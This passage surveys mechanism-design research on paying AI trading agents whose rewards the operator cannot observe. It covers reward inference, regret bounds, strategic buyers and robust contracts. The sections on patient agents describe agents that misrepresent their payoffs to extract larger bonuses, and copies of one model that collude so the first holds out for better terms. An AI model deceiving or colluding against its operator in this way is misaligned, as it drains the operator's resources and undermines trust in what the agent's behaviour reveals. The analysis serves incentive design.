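The mediator is guaranteed to pay no more on average in the long run than a baseline scheme would, but that baseline is itself expensive. It tops up every action until all of them earn the agent the same maximum. For the trading agents with T = 5, it would pay each agent 2 for every honest shipment, which is the whole gain from cooperation over mutual defection. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that a cheaper baseline may exist. Charging agents for defection avoids this expense.

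### When the designer never sees the agent's rewards

Most outsiders cannot get even a noisy record of an agent's rewards. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a principal who sees the agent's actions but not its rewards. In each round, the principal offers a payment for each action. The agent, which knows its own rewards, takes the action with the highest sum of reward and payment. The principal then sees which action the agent took and how much the principal benefited from it.

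Each choice the agent makes gives the principal a set of inequalities that the agent's rewards must satisfy. If a trading agent ships good products when the bonus for them is 2.2 and bad ones when it is 1.8, its gain from cheating lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The principal can use any set of rewards that satisfies all the inequalities so far as its estimate. Only the differences between rewards matter. If the principal varies the payments at random, the agent's choices eventually rule out every estimate that gets these differences wrong, and they rule out large errors sooner than small ones.

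The algorithm first pays the maximum for each action once, to see what the action is worth to the principal. It then offers random payments with a probability that falls in proportion to the number of rounds played. In all other rounds, it estimates which action would leave the principal best off after paying for it, and offers just enough to induce that action plus a safety margin. The margin shrinks as the random offers accumulate.

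Dogan and colleagues state that the principal's total loss, compared with knowing all the rewards from the start, grows no faster than √(N log N) over N rounds. The random offers in the printed schedule look too infrequent to achieve this. With the setting that did best in their experiments, the algorithm makes about 100 random offers in 2,100 rounds and only about 220 in a million. As a result, its margin after a million rounds is only a quarter smaller than after 2,100. Since it pays the margin in nearly every round, the total loss should grow almost in proportion to N. More frequent random offers would shrink the margin faster but would use more rounds for experimenting.

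The algorithm was tested in a simulation of patients who should take statins every day. A healthcare provider offered weekly payments for four levels of adherence over 2,100 weeks, roughly from age 40 to 80, without knowing how much each patient valued the treatment. The estimates moved towards the true values, and the provider increasingly picked the right level to pay for. Lengthening the initial phase of random payments from 13 to 19 weeks cut the loss by about 71%, but extending it to 26 weeks made the loss worse.

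### Why a patient agent may misrepresent its payoffs

Dogan and colleagues' agent takes its best action in each round and ignores the effect on the principal's later offers. They point out that it could do better by acting as if it had different rewards. In one of their examples, three actions are worth 0, 4 and 3 to the agent and 1, 8 and 2 to the principal. Both prefer the second action, so a principal who knew this would pay nothing. But if the agent always acts as if the third action were worth 9.5, the principal has to pay 5.5 to get the second one. The agent's total rises from 4 to 9.5 and the principal's falls from 8 to 2.5. The agent has to know the principal's payoffs and method to find the most profitable pretence, and Dogan and colleagues consider such knowledge rare in practice.

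A much simpler pretence can also pay if the agent is patient. Suppose the marketplace operator offers a trading agent a bonus of 2.2 for each honest shipment. The agent's real gain from cheating is 2, and its partner always cooperates. If the agent refuses the bonus and cheats for k weeks in a row, the operator concludes that the temptation must be larger and raises the bonus to 3 for good. An agent that accepts at once gets 5.2 a week. One that holds out gets 5 a week for k weeks and 6 a week after that. Holding out pays if

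0.8 × δᵏ/(1−δ) > 0.2 × (1−δᵏ)/(1−δ)

which simplifies to δᵏ > 0.2.

At δ = 0.4, the operator can prevent this by waiting two weeks before raising the bonus. The required wait rises to 16 weeks at δ = 0.9 and to 804 weeks, or more than 15 years, at δ = 0.998. Waiting is harmful if the agent's temptation really is larger, because the agent cheats until the operator raises the bonus.

A guarantee for learning from such agents therefore needs an upper bound on δ. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) proves this for a seller who repeatedly offers goods to the same buyer and tries to learn what the buyer would pay. If the buyer discounts the future, the seller can make its average loss approach zero. The smallest achievable loss grows as the buyer becomes more patient, and against a buyer that doesn't discount at all, every pricing algorithm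 loses a fixed amount per round on average. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab and colleagues, 2022) applies the operator's remedy more generally, using a learner that reacts slowly to each observation so that a discounting agent gains little by misleading it.

The designer thus needs the lowest plausible value of δ to set the charge, and the highest to decide how slowly to react to the agent's behaviour.

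### Learning from a succession of agents

In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022), a principal hires a series of agents for one period each. The principal knows some of the actions an agent can take, but there may be others, and it has no probabilities for them. It sees which action each agent chooses, including the cost to the agent, and can use this in the next contract. An agent gains nothing by holding out for a better offer, because it won't be there to collect it.

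Carroll showed in 2015 that, for a single period, the contract with the best worst-case payoff for the principal pays the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose the known action produces 9 on average and costs the agent 1. With a share of one third, the agent can earn 3 − 1 = 2. It will choose an unknown action only if that earns it at least 2, so the action must produce at least 6, and the principal keeps at least 4. A share of one half guarantees the principal only 3.5, and a share of one quarter only 3.75.

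Liu shows that paying a share remains optimal when the principal can learn, but the best share depends on how the agents are related:

- If each agent's actions have nothing to do with those of earlier agents, the principal learns nothing and offers the one-period contract every time.
- If actions can appear but never disappear, any action that the principal has seen remains available. With two periods and one known action, the principal offers the first agent a larger share than the one-period contract would, because a valuable action is then less likely to stay hidden.
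- If all agents have the same actions, a choice also rules out every action that the agent would have liked better. In the same two-period case, the principal offers the first agent a smaller share.

For AI agents, these cases might correspond to unrelated models from different developers, successive upgrades of one model, and copies of one model. With copies, an operator could learn from the first how to pay the next. But copies that all maximise the same firm's profit over time would behave like one long-lived agent, and the first could hold out to get the others better terms.
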